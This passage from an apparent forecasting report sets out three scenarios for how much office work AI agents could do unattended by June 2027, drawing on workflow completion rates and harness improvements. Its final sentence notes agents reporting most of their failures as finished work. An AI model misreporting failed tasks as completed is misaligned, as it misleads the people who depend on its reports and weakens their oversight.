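The last column uses the completion rates that start from 45%. Even at 86%, one long workflow in seven would contain an error, so most office jobs of this length would still need a check. But agents could do more unattended than these averages suggest, because their successes are concentrated in certain kinds of work. A company could run trials to find those kinds and check only the rest.

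**If all causes continue,** agents could handle many routine jobs of an hour or two unattended. They might update customer records from a batch of emails, reconcile expense claims or prepare a regular report from several programs. The work would need a clear finished state, reversible actions and a successful trial. People would still check payments, legal filings, messages to customers, and work that depends on taste or a rapidly changing screen. An early sign would be a completion rate of nearly 70% by June 2027, together with new harnesses that still improve the latest models as much as StateAct improved Opus 4.8. Agents would also have to start completing the workflows longer than 163 minutes, which every model in the June 2026 breakdown failed.

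**If only the continuing drivers remain,** unattended work would consist mostly of short tasks and repetitive jobs whose results a script can verify, such as copying invoice details into an accounting program and comparing the totals. For longer jobs, an agent would prepare the work and a person would review it before anything was sent or paid. Tasks with conflicting instructions would need a check partway through, because an early misunderstanding can make all the later work wrong. The completion rate would be about 62% in June 2027. The clearest sign of this scenario would be new models continuing to improve in an unchanged harness while new harnesses add almost nothing to the best model's performance.

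**If the continuing drivers slow as well,** agents would do little unattended that they can't already do. They would edit office files, change settings, fill in standard forms and run procedures that people had already tested. On long workflows, they would still produce drafts for a person to finish. The number of people using agents could still grow quickly, because computer use is not yet a mainstream part of most people's work, as Forlini notes, and falling prices would make more small jobs worth delegating. The completion rate would be only about 53% in June 2027, although a single run of 108 workflows couldn't reliably distinguish that from 62%. Two or three successive models that barely improved in the same harness would be stronger evidence of a slowdown, especially if they still reported most of their failures as finished work.
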